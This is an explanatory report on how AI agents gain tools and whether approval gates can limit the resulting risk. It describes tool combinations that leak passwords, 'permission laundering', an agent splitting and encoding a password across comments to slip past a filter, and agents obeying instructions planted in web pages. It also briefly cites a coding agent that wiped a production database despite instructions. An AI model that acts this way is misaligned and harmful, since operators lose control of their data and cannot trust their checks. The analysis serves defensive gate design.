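# How Risk Grows as AI Agents Gain Tools, and Whether Approval Gates Can Bound It

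## Agents, tools and registration gates

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, uses the result to choose its next step, and continues until it finishes the task or gives up. A tool is a function that reads from or changes something outside the model, such as a search engine, a company's files, an email account or a payment system. A model without tools can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of such a model as its hands, because the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

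An agent can gain abilities after release without any change to its model. For example, it can move money once a user connects it to a payment service. To control this growth, operators can require every new tool to pass a review, here called a registration gate, before an agent may use it. It is unclear what such a gate can guarantee, because the reviewer examines one tool, while any harm comes from an agent that may have many.

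### How an agent calls a tool

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in 2024 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The MCP project compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same kind of plug. An application such as Claude or ChatGPT acts as the host, which coordinates the model and keeps a separate connection to each server. A server is a program that offers one or more tools and may run on the user's machine or elsewhere.

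The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), illustrates a call with a weather service. The host first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns a name (get_weather), a one-sentence description, and a schema, a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool accepts (here, a city name or zip code). The model reads the list alongside the user's question and picks the tool. The host then sends the server the tool's name and the input "New York", the server runs the function, and the reply (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back to the model as text. The model only writes the request, and ordinary software carries it out, so an operator can put a check between the request and its execution.

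Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's list of tools may change over time. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse calls. Under the protocol's design principles, servers should be easy to build and "highly composable", no server can see into another, and only the host holds the full conversation. The developer of a server therefore cannot know which other tools a given agent will have.

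### Skills and registries

A skill is a folder containing a file of written instructions, and often scripts and reference documents, that teaches an agent a particular task. Under the open Agent Skills format, an agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. When a task matches, it reads and follows the full instructions, running the bundled scripts where necessary. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. Claude could already understand PDFs but had little ability to fill in forms, so the skill supplies instructions for filling them in and a script that extracts a form's fields. A skill counts as a kind of tool because installing it changes what the agent can do.

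*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats skills and connection protocols as solving adjacent problems and expects mature services to need both. But they differ for a reviewer. An MCP tool comes with a schema, whereas a skill, as *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out, has no formal statement of its preconditions, side effects or dependencies, and runs with all of the agent's access rights.

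People and agents find tools in catalogues called registries. Some public registries host the tools' files, while others, according to *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), only index servers whose files are on GitHub or personal websites. The official MCP registry, as *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) describes it, checks a publisher's GitHub identity and, where relevant, control of a web domain. It stores descriptions but no code, and leaves the security of the code to the package sites that host it, so a listing there shows who published a tool but not whether the tool is safe.

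### Four ways an agent gains tools

The most familiar way for an agent to gain tools is for a person to install a server or a skill. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others by reading the bundled files and looking for instructions that would connect the agent to unknown outside systems. *Skilldex* (2026), a package manager for skills, supports this decision by proposing a list of skills for human review before the agent starts work.

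An agent can also find and adopt tools itself. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) presents Mimosa, a system for scientific research that scans port ranges on the local network before each task to find available MCP servers. Rhea, a server in *Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025), replaces a fixed list with a search over thousands of tools, so the tools an agent gets depend on the problem it describes. In either case, a person may have approved the whole collection, but nobody chose the specific tools for each task.

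The third route is for the agent to write the tool. Anthropic encourages users to ask Claude to turn its successful approaches into reusable instructions and code within a skill, and hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. (How well self-written tools work, and how they fail, is a separate body of evidence.)

Finally, an agent can inherit tools from an earlier one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads skills from a folder in the project and another in the user's home directory. If one agent saves a skill there on Monday, an agent that starts work on Tuesday has it too, without anyone having to decide anything. Inheritance makes it easy to lose track of where a tool came from. A gate that checks only installations by people would miss three of the four routes. To cover all four, the gate must check each tool when it becomes callable, whoever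 or whatever supplied it.

### The growth of public tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the best picture of the tools agents can now call. Stein searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, then added servers from the registry Smithery and two well-known lists. Removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code cut the 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, from November 2024 to February 2026. The comparable number of tools in January 2025 was about 4,900.

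A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. As a check, fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model on 81% of them. Stein found that, among the 3,854 servers with download records, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in sixteen months, mainly because developers took up general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer. The small group of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

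The shift is large, but its size depends on the method. Downloads measure installations, not calls, and an installation is typically a developer adding a browser-control server to a coding agent. Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, which gives more weight to servers with many tools. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools when they are not weighted by downloads. The data exclude companies' private tools, so the total is a lower bound on what agents can call.

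The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Once coding agents build tools for other agents, human effort no longer limits the supply, and Stein warns that tool creation may grow beyond human oversight. A single trace in the repository, such as a coding agent's name on one contribution, is enough for a server to count towards the 62%, so the figure combines servers that a person designed and an AI helped to type with those that an AI built alone. The method also misses AI help that left no label. It also excludes tools that agents make for their own use and never publish, and Stein acknowledges that monitoring public repositories will stop being useful if agents come to build tools as they need them. A registration gate would face a longer queue, because the number of proposals would grow faster than the number of reviewers.

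### What a registration gate is

*Tool integration and management practices*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, for companies that run agents, gives an unusually explicit account of such a gate. It describes five levels of maturity. At the first, there is no central registry and each team connects tools as it likes. At the fourth, "registration is a gate on production use", so live systems may not use unregistered tools. At the fifth, a new tool must pass checks on its registration, protocol, policy and monitoring before any agent can call it.

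AWS's *Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* calls for reviewers to scan the tool's interface specification for security risks, assess the permissions it needs, map where its data flows, and check how it verifies identity. The registry entry then records the approved version, the permissions, the sensitivity of the data, and the review's date and expiry date. Each approval covers only one version, and the system blocks unapproved tools by default.

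A list alone does none of this. AWS says it is a common mistake to keep the registry as a static document, which agents can bypass by calling an unapproved tool directly. Even AWS's own gateway, the service that agents' calls pass through, lets any agent that reaches it use any tool an administrator has added, unless a separate policy forbids the call. AWS (2026) released a registry product for general use on August 31. According to its documentation, a publisher submits a record, a curator approves or rejects it, and people and agents can then find the approved records by searching. This approval controls only what an agent can discover, so the operator needs a further check at the moment of the call to control what the agent can call.

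Passing a gate also shows only that a tool meets the gate's criteria. AWS's *Implement tool registry and catalog management* recommends rejecting tools with incomplete documentation. This rule is sensible but mostly addresses reliability, so a fully documented tool could pass and still be dangerous.

An agent has a set of tools $T$, and someone or something proposes adding a tool $t$. If the gate accepts $t$, the agent's set becomes $T \cup \{t\}$. The fields in the AWS registry entry describe only $t$, not the tools already in $T$. Yet under the same guidance, every tool an agent can reach is part of its "effective privilege surface", which depends on the whole set.

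### Reach, permission and disposition

Discussions of agent risk often run together what an agent could do, what it is allowed to do, and what it tends to do.

Reach is everything the agent could bring about with the tools it can call. Stein's term "action space" is a close equivalent. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses the similar term "affordances" in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* for the resources and opportunities that determine which capabilities a system can express in its situation. Different tools can give an agent the same reach. Stein notes that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through the dedicated Drive tool, if the user enables it, but also through a browser tool with the user's login or a code-execution tool with the right access tokens. An operator who rejects the Drive tool but approves the browser may not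 have reduced the agent's reach. Reach also depends on the model, since a more capable one can carry out longer plans with the same tools.

Permission is what the operator's rules allow, and its effect depends on whether anything outside the model enforces those rules. At the lowest maturity level in AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, authorization relies on the agent's own reasoning, so only its instructions keep it from using off-limits systems. At higher levels, software outside the model checks each call against a policy and refuses those that break it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, mentions a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to make no changes. The system was still able to delete the data, and a rule that exists only as an instruction is only as reliable as the model's tendency to follow it.

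That inclination is part of the model's disposition, which is how likely it is to use its reach in a given way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) helps to separate disposition from reach with a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Reach concerns what would happen if the agent tried, and disposition concerns whether it tries. Disposition can vary with the situation. For example, an agent may obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page it reads. According to Stein, the model determines the tendency to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions.

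A registration gate controls an agent's reach by determining which tools it can call. It doesn't change the model, though a skill can also shift the agent's disposition because it consists partly of instructions.

### Three possible limits

To ask whether a gate can bound risk, one has to say what the bound is on. The simplest is a limit on number: the agent may hold at most $k$ tools. A limit on reach names certain forbidden outcomes, such as sending customer records outside the company, and requires that the agent be unable to bring them about. A limit on expected harm fixes a budget $B$ for a given period and requires

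$$\sum_o P(o)\,h(o) \le B,$$

where $o$ runs over the possible harmful outcomes, $P(o)$ is the expected number of times each one occurs in the period, and $h(o)$ is the damage each time.

A gate can enforce the first limit by counting, but counting is little help with the second. One browser tool may give an agent more reach than fifty narrow ones. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) argues that capabilities are a better unit of analysis than tools, because GitHub's MCP server alone lets an agent commit code and read proposed changes, among other things. Conversely, an agent could acquire a hundred tools that each report the weather in a different country and barely extend its reach.

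A limit on an agent's reach also does not determine its expected harm. Suppose an agent can make payments of at most $100 and sends one in a thousand to the wrong account. No single payment is a catastrophe, but over a million payments the expected loss is up to $100,000. Conversely, an agent that could empty the company's account might stay within a harm budget because it is very unlikely to do so. That guarantee rests on an estimate of the agent's disposition, which a change of model or a new form of attack can make wrong even if the agent's tools stay the same.

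Any of these limits must also hold after every approval. Starting from a set $T_0$, a gate receives a sequence of proposals $t_1, t_2, t_3, \ldots$ with no obvious end. The question is whether some rule for accepting and rejecting them keeps the chosen limit intact at every step, and what information the gate would need about the tools, the model and how people use both to apply that rule.

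## How reach grows with each tool, and why safe tools can form an unsafe set

How much a tool adds to an agent's reach depends on which tools the agent already has. A tool that sends data to a web address adds little to an agent that can read only weather reports, but a great deal to one that can read the company's payroll. Predicting the effect of a gate's approval therefore requires some account of what the tools make possible together.

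### Combination rules and closure

Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, offers such an account, building on a framework from an earlier paper. The framework starts from a finite list $V$ of capabilities. A capability can be a tool, or something that tools make possible, such as knowing a password. A combination rule states that certain capabilities, all present together, make a further one available:

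$$s_1 \wedge s_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge s_k \Rightarrow v.$$

Here $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the rule's preconditions and $v$ is its result. The closure of a set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is what one gets by applying all the rules until nothing new appears. The calculation runs in rounds. It starts from $C_0 = A$, and each round adds the result of every rule whose preconditions are already present:

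$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \{v : S \Rightarrow v \text{ is a rule and } S \subseteq C_i\}.$$

Every round except the last adds at least one capability, so the process must stop. If $F$ is the set of forbidden outcomes, then $A$ is safe when $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$.

A faster method gives each rule a counter of its missing preconditions. When a capability becomes available, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, that rule's result becomes available too. The work grows in proportion to $n + mk$, where $n$ is the number of capabilities, $m$ the number of rules and $k$ the largest number of preconditions in any rule. A computer can therefore easily handle thousands of tools.

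An agent's closure never shrinks when it gains a tool, so any subset of a safe set of tools is safe, and adding tools to an unsafe set never makes it safe. Spera proves that, for the same reason, no list of rules can represent a condition that a further tool might undo, such as "the agent has an even number of tools". The more relevant limit for operators is that the framework can't represent a safeguard, such as a filter that strips passwords from outgoing messages, as an added tool. They would have to represent it by changing the rules.

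### Two safe tools that leak a password

Suppose a coding agent is to receive two tools. The tool load_settings opens a project's settings file, which contains the database passwords. The tool send_to_web sends text to any web address. The forbidden outcome is leaked passwords, and there are three rules:

- load_settings ⇒ knows passwords
- send_to_web ⇒ can send text outside
- knows passwords ∧ can send text outside ⇒ leaked passwords

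With no tools, the closure is empty. When the operator adds load_settings, the agent can read the passwords but cannot send anything, so the last rule does not apply and the calculation stops. A reviewer can reasonably approve the tool, since the agent may need a password to test its code and cannot disclose it to anyone outside.

When the operator adds send_to_web, computing the closure takes two rounds. The first round establishes that the agent knows the passwords and can send text outside. These are the two preconditions of the last rule, so the second round adds leaked passwords to the closure.

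| Installed set | What the closure adds | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | yes |
| load_settings | knows passwords | yes |
| send_to_web | can send text outside | yes |
| both | knows passwords, can send text outside, leaked passwords | no |

The order makes no difference. If send_to_web is added first, it passes, and load_settings then completes the leak. The two tools form a minimal unsafe set, a set that can reach a forbidden outcome but no longer can if any one tool is removed. The leak needs both tools, so the operator can prevent it by withholding either.

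The closure describes what the agent can reach, not what it is inclined to do, but a leak would not require an attacker. The agent might, for example, attach the settings file to a bug report while trying to help. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) defines the threat as individually authorised calls that add up to permissions no single policy was meant to grant. On that definition, checking each call separately would miss the threat, just as checking each tool separately does. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to an outside address, passing every per-tool permission check. They call this "permission laundering". Summarising also makes the leak harder to detect, because a filter that searched outgoing text for passages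 from the document might find none.

### Why one-at-a-time review fails, and when it works

Reviewing tools one at a time can miss forbidden outcomes that need more than one tool. If a gate judges each tool by what it can do alone, and the agent can use all its approved tools together, the gate can approve every tool in an unsafe set without misjudging any of them.

An operator can avoid the conclusion by making one of the premises false, either by having the gate check the whole set or by keeping the two tools in separate sessions. Separation works only if nothing passes between the sessions, because two agents that exchange messages can do together what one agent with both sets of tools could do. Spera's framework pools their capabilities for this reason. The premise that some harms need several tools is empirical, and how often it holds for real tools has to be measured.

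Formally, safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. To prove this, suppose the only rule is $p_1 \wedge p_2 \Rightarrow f$, where $f$ is forbidden. Then $\mathrm{cl}(\{p_1\}) = \{p_1\}$ and $\mathrm{cl}(\{p_2\}) = \{p_2\}$, so both sets are safe. Their union is unsafe because $\mathrm{cl}(\{p_1, p_2\}) = \{p_1, p_2, f\}$, which contains $f$.

Two safe sets $A$ and $B$ cannot form an unsafe union if every rule has a single precondition. Each capability in $\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B)$ either was there at the start or a rule produced it from exactly one other capability. Tracing it back therefore gives a single chain that ends at a starting capability in $A$ or $B$. This means every capability in $\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B)$ is also in $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ or $\mathrm{cl}(B)$, so if neither of those contains a forbidden outcome, $\mathrm{cl}(A \cup B)$ doesn't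 either.

Spera states the theorem too strongly, applying it to every list of rules and adding in a remark that any system with rules that join several preconditions will have the problem. But two tools may combine into something harmless, or into something that one of them could do anyway. Safe sets of tools can combine into an unsafe one exactly when some minimal unsafe set has at least two members. Any one tool from that minimal set is safe alone, and so are the remaining tools without it, but together they are unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set is a single tool, then a set is safe whenever each of its tools is, and reviewing them one by one always gives the right answer.

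### Older forms of the result

Combination rules are an old idea in logic. A statement of the form "if all of these hold, then that holds" is a Horn clause, and the closure is the set of facts that follow from a list of such clauses. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski proved in 1976 that the round-by-round calculation finds exactly those facts. Datalog, the database language in Spera's title, consists of such clauses. Spera acknowledges that the resemblance is classical and presents the exact match, in both directions, as new. The match is useful in practice because database researchers already know how to record which starting facts each conclusion depends on, so a gate that refuses send_to_web can also report that the refusal depends on load_settings.

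Security researchers found a similar failure in the 1980s. Some computers held both secret and public data, and one definition of security for them was non-interference, which required that nothing done by users with secret access could change what public users saw. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that systems can each have this property while the larger system formed by connecting them lacks it.

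A standard textbook device illustrates the mechanism. It takes two secret bits, $H_1$ and $H_2$, generates a random bit $R$, and publishes

$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It also passes $R$ to the secret users as a key. On its own the device is secure, because $L$ looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. Now suppose an engineer runs a wire from the key output to the second input, so that $H_2 = R$. The two copies of $R$ cancel, $L = H_1$, and the device publishes the secret.

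Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference still holds after systems are connected, as long as there is no feedback, meaning that no output returns to an earlier input. This offers little reassurance about agents, which are feedback loops by design because every tool result goes back to the model. The parallel is not exact, however, because non-interference concerns what an observer can infer, and the password leak would happen without any loop.

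The remedy is more useful for gates. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a stronger property, restrictiveness, that still holds when systems that have it are connected. Security researchers kept looking for other such properties, and Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, was still studying how the properties of components behave in the systems built from them.

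An operator can copy this approach by holding each tool to a stricter standard than being safe alone. Suppose the gate refuses every tool that can send text outside the company. The reviewer still looks at one tool at a time, but no approved set can leak the passwords, because every leak requires a tool that sends text out. In general, a one-at-a-time gate keeps an agent away from the forbidden outcomes if it refuses at least one member of every minimal unsafe set. The drawback is that even an agent with no access to passwords can't email a customer. The operator also still has to think about combinations, because somebody must work out the unsafe sets before choosing which tools to refuse.

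### Diminishing returns and one-step warnings

The framework's original paper also states several stronger theorems, some of which are false. One of the false ones is that closure has diminishing returns, meaning that a tool never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. If this were true, a gate could measure what a tool adds on its own and treat that as the most it could add for any agent. The paper's own three-element example disproves the theorem. Starting from nothing, $p_1$ and $p_2$ each add one capability, but together they add three. An agent that already has $p_1$ therefore gains two capabilities from $p_2$, one of which is the forbidden outcome.

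The proof goes wrong by treating the number of elements in a closure as if it were a rank, a kind of measure that does show diminishing returns. The dimension of the space that a set of vectors spans is one example. A simple count of capabilities need not behave in this way. Write $g(A)$ for the size of $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. Diminishing returns means that, for all sets $X$ and $Y$,

$$g(X) + g(Y) \ge g(X \cup Y) + g(X \cap Y).$$

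Let $X$ and $Y$ be closures. Their intersection is also closed, so $g(X \cap Y) = |X \cap Y|$, and the inequality reduces to $|\mathrm{cl}(X \cup Y)| \le |X \cup Y|$, which holds only if joining the two sets produces nothing new. The count therefore shows diminishing returns only if tools never combine. Conversely, if tools never combine, the closure of a set is the union of its members' closures, so enlarging the set can only increase its overlap with what a new tool would add. The ceiling therefore fails exactly when tools combine, which is when a gate would need it.

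The original paper also concludes that choosing the tool with the largest immediate gain at every step secures at least 63% of the best possible gain. That guarantee fails without diminishing returns. Suppose tools $a$ and $b$ unlock 100 capabilities together and nothing separately, while $c$ and $d$ each unlock one alone. With two choices, the step-by-step method takes $c$ and $d$ and gains 4 capabilities, counting the tools themselves, while taking $a$ and $b$ would gain 102. A reviewer who used the same ranking to choose which proposals to examine closely would study $c$ and $d$ and overlook $a$ and $b$.

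*Unsafe Only in Combination* assumes the opposite. It treats the risk from untrusted content, private data and a channel to the outside as superadditive, meaning that the combined risk exceeds the sum of the separate risks. This seems the better default for security. An agent that reads strangers' web pages, holds customer records and can send email gives an attacker a place to plant instructions, something to steal and a way to get it out.

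Another of the original paper's theorems, on early warning, defines a near-miss frontier, which contains each capability that is safe to add and is the only missing precondition of some rule. The "first-step lemma" states that every safe addition of something new lies on this frontier. The lemma fails when nothing is installed and the only rule is $p_1 \wedge p_2 \Rightarrow f$. The rule lacks two preconditions, so the frontier is empty, yet $p_1$ is new and safe to add. Adding $p_1$ enlarges the closure only by $p_1$ itself, but the proof takes any growth in the closure to mean that some rule was one step from applying. The paper's claim that its map of safe additions is complete depends on this lemma, and *Capability Safety as Datalog* keeps the same definition of the frontier.

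The error matters for harms that build up slowly. If a forbidden outcome needs five tools, a system that looks one step ahead reports nothing after three approvals, because two of the rule's preconditions are still unmet. The outcome is one step away only after the fourth approval. Even then, the frontier as defined leaves out the fifth tool, because it lists only safe additions. A gate that computes the closure of each proposed set will still reject the fifth tool in time, but by then people have come to rely on the other four, and the fifth may be the one they need most.

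### What is easy to compute, and what is hard

There is a fast way to decide whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set, although both papers state that this problem is coNP-complete. Problems in that class have no known fast solution, and a fast method for any one of them would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false. The method here first computes the closure of the set and confirms that it contains a forbidden outcome. Then, for each tool, it computes the closure of the set without that tool and confirms that it contains no forbidden outcome. No other subsets need checking, since any subset of a safe set is safe. This takes one closure per tool plus one, which is three for the password example and 21 for a set of twenty tools.

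The original proof bases its hardness claim on a problem about a list of groups. The task is to decide whether a given set includes at least one member of every group, and would miss some group if any element were removed. This too is easy to check directly. The hard problems in that literature involve finding all such sets. In *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera derives the claim again from database theory instead of correcting it.

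Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder because there can be so many. Suppose a harmful outcome takes ten steps, and either of two interchangeable tools can perform each step. Such substitutes are common. For example, a browser can replace a dedicated Google Drive tool. Each choice of one tool per step is a minimal unsafe set, so twenty tools can form $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ of them. With three tools per step, there are 59,049. With thirty steps and two tools for each, there are more than a billion.

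The original paper recommends computing the list once, in advance, and comparing each new set of tools with it. Spera estimates that a comparison takes as many operations as the number of listed sets times the number of tools, or up to 20,480 here. Computing a fresh closure takes about $n + mk$ operations for $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules with at most $k$ preconditions each. The example has 31 capabilities (the twenty tools, the ten steps and the outcome) and 21 rules with at most ten preconditions each, so a fresh closure takes about 241 operations. A gate that has the rules can therefore compute the closure for each new set of tools and does not need the list.

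An operator might also ask how many more tools the agent could receive before a forbidden outcome came within reach. If some tools can each perform several steps, the answer is the smallest number of tools that covers all the missing steps. Finding it is a version of the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Small numbers are still manageable. For example, a computer can test all 161,700 possible groups of three from 100 candidate tools. An operator can therefore check the next tool easily, and the next two or three with some effort, but may be unable to tell in general how many tools away a forbidden outcome is.

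### Where the rules come from

All these calculations assume someone has written down the right rules. The closure leaves out any rule that nobody has thought of, so the set passes. The rules also depend on facts that can change while the list of tools stays the same. If a colleague adds a payment key to the settings file next month, load_settings will give the agent that key without any proposal for a gate to review. A more capable model may also manage a combination that an older one could not. Jiang and colleagues state similar limits for their own defence, which covers only explicit data movements that their software can detect and relies on the tools' declarations.

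Rules can also be too coarse. If send_to_web could reach only the company's own server, the rules above would flag a leak that cannot happen. To avoid this, the operator would have to split "can send text outside" into finer capabilities, and would then have more rules to write and maintain.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent's fifty-first tool creates 50 new pairs and 1,225 new groups of three. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous, independent of the other pairs. The chance that at least one pair is dangerous is about 4% with ten tools (45 pairs), about 71% with fifty tools (1,225 pairs), and over 99% with a hundred. Real pairs are not independent, because a tool that can send text outside is dangerous alongside every tool that reads secrets. But because combinations grow so quickly, a review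 process that works for a small agent can fail for a large one even if the reviewers are just as careful.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The proof has three elements and one rule. One objection is that it shows nothing new, because anyone who keeps a bank card and its PIN in separate places already understands the point. The original paper argues that this simplicity is a strength, because it shows that the failure doesn't depend on any complicated feature of the system.

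Approval processes invite people to infer that an agent is safe because every tool was reviewed. The theorem is mathematically trivial, but it shows that this inference is invalid and identifies what an operator would have to change to make it valid. It does not show that any particular agent is at risk. The original paper goes too far when it concludes that any design relying on guarantees for single components is incomplete, however carefully people design the components. A gate that refuses every outbound tool relies on such a guarantee and does prevent the leak. The specific guarantee that fails is that a tool is safe when used alone.

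### The code-execution objection

A stronger objection is that the theorem is correct but may not matter for current agents, many of which can run code. Such an agent can write its own file reader and web request in a few lines, so it had most of the reach of load_settings and send_to_web before anyone proposed them. On this view, registering a new tool mainly gives the agent access to accounts, data or networks that were otherwise closed to it.

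In the framework, this claim means that code execution alone makes a long list of capabilities available. If the code runs on a machine that stores the passwords and has an open internet connection, the code tool can leak them without any other tool. It is then a minimal unsafe set with one member, and even a gate that checks each tool separately should refuse it.

An operator who wants the agent to write software can instead run the code in a sandbox, a closed environment with no secrets and no network connection. The agent can compute almost anything there with almost no effect on the outside world. Once it gets other tools, their combinations matter again, and more pairs become dangerous because code can supply the intermediate steps that narrow tools lack. Suppose the agent receives load_settings and a narrow tool that posts short comments on a public bug tracker. A filter might catch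 a password in a comment, but an agent that can run code can split the password into pieces, encode them and spread them over a dozen innocent-looking comments.

The objection is therefore right about what deserves review. For an agent that runs code, the important additions are credentials, network routes and data, and some of these are not tools. An access token, for example, is only a string of characters, and an agent that finds one in a file gains access to an account without anyone registering a new tool. An approval gate for such an agent would have to treat credentials and connections as capabilities, as it does tools.

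### How usefulness grows with more tools

If new tools mattered only for access, tools that only calculate or look things up should do little for a capable model. *SciToolAgent-Evo* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its agent draws on about 500 scientific tools from biology, chemistry and materials science. It starts with full descriptions of half of them, and can search the other half but has only a few basic facts about each.

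The agent then works through a set of training tasks. When it fails one, it tries three more times with greater randomness, and if an attempt succeeds, it compares the failed and successful runs and stores the lesson. When it uses an unfamiliar tool successfully, it completes the tool's description and moves the tool to the familiar half, which counts as acquiring it. The underlying model, GPT-5.4-mini, does not change. Tang and colleagues tested the agent at five points during training.

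| Training completed | Tools acquired | Stored skills | Planning accuracy | Hit rate on initially unknown tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 47.25% | 55.30% |
| 25% | 39 | 80 | 67.03% | 83.09% |
| 50% | 62 | 147 | 68.13% | 85.29% |
| 75% | 69 | 214 | 71.43% | 86.76% |
| 100% | 76 | 268 | 73.62% | 88.24% |

Planning accuracy rose by almost 20 points as the agent acquired its first 39 tools, and by fewer than 7 points over the next 37. The gain per tool was uneven. The 23 tools of the second quarter added about 0.05 points each, while the 7 tools of the third quarter added about 0.47 each, nearly as much as each of the first 39. But the later gains are too small to support much interpretation. All five accuracy figures match whole numbers of tasks out of 91 (43, 61, 62, 65 and 67), which suggests that the last three gains were only one, three and two tasks.

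The curve also combines several causes. The agent was collecting skills and lessons at the same time as tools, and it could call unfamiliar tools from the beginning, as the starting hit rate of 55% shows. So the figures measure how well the agent knew its tools more than how many it could use. When Tang and colleagues stopped the agent from moving any tools to the familiar half, overall accuracy fell from 67.22% to 51.53%, whereas removing the stored skills lowered it by 3.23 points and removing the lessons by 1.57. The loss was greatest on long tasks. Accuracy fell from 85.71% to 78.10% on tasks that need one or two tools, and from 36.84% to 13.16% on tasks that need five to ten. Combination rules would predict this, because a ten-step task fails if one step is missing, although harder tasks are also more likely to fail for other reasons.

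In these results, better knowledge of scientific calculators and databases made the agent considerably more useful, which is evidence against the view that only access matters. The evidence isn't conclusive, because this agent chains existing tools together and does not write its own code, and a coding agent might have gained less.

An average can level off even when every task depends on a combination of tools, so the flattening does not establish diminishing returns. A task that needs four tools becomes possible all at once, when the agent has the fourth. Over hundreds of tasks, these jumps come at different times, so the average rises smoothly. It rises fastest at the start if the agent learns the most widely useful tools early. A forbidden outcome also becomes possible when the agent has the last tool it requires, and it may not appear in any benchmark. The tool that completes an unsafe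 set could therefore be added where the curve is flat and leave the average score unchanged.

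## How often approved tools combine into harm

Spera's theorem shows that tools can each pass a review and still do harm together, but not how often this happens. In 2026, several research groups tried to measure how often it does, mostly using skills because public registries hold so many of them. Their rates range from 0% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted. Some counted pairs of skills that could do harm in principle, while others counted harmful actions a model attempted or harm that occurred in a test environment.

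### Counting possible routes

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count of possible routes to harm. The researchers took their skills from ClawHub, a public registry for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Their crawler tried 5,128 entries and obtained 1,520. The losses seem to have had little to do with the skills' contents, since 269 of the 286 skills logged as failures downloaded normally on a second attempt.

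The method, SkillReact, works much like a simple automatic gate. A scanner searches each skill's instructions and code for wording that indicates any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, connecting to outside addresses or starting other programs. Ten forbidden patterns each list capabilities that should not occur together. A skill fails if it matches a pattern by itself, and a pair fails if only their combined capabilities match one, so each pattern acts as a combination rule with a forbidden outcome.

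Of the 1,520 skills, 869 failed alone and 651 passed. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs (651 × 650 / 2), and the scanner flagged 47,075 of them, or 22.25%. The last column of the table gives the results of a later human audit.

| Forbidden pattern | Capabilities it joins | Flagged pairs | Upheld, of 20 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | read environment settings, connect out | 17,808 | 5 |
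| Credential theft | use credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | use credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | read system details, connect out | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | read environment settings, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | connect out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
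| Lateral movement | use credentials, connect out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

There are many flagged pairs because two fairly small groups of skills can combine in many ways. A skill that both reads files and connects out fails when checked alone, so every data-exfiltration pair must join a skill that only reads with one that only connects. The counts in the table are consistent only if the 651 skills include 159 that only read and 212 that only connect, which gives 159 × 212 = 33,708 pairs. If an operator kept those 212 connecting skills apart from the rest, at most 2,254 of the 47,075 flagged pairs would remain, because only three of the ten patterns don't need an outgoing connection. This is the stricter one-at-a-time standard from the previous section, and here it would remove at least 95% of the flagged pairs but require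 separating a third of the skills.

### From flagged pairs to plausible risks

The scanner's labels are weak. It reads prose as well as code, so a remark such as "no API keys needed" can make it record access to credentials. To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabel 50 of the skills. They compared the two sets of labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.17 over the eight capabilities. It was 0.50 for outgoing connections but only 0.03, barely above chance, for reading files, which is half of the most common pattern.

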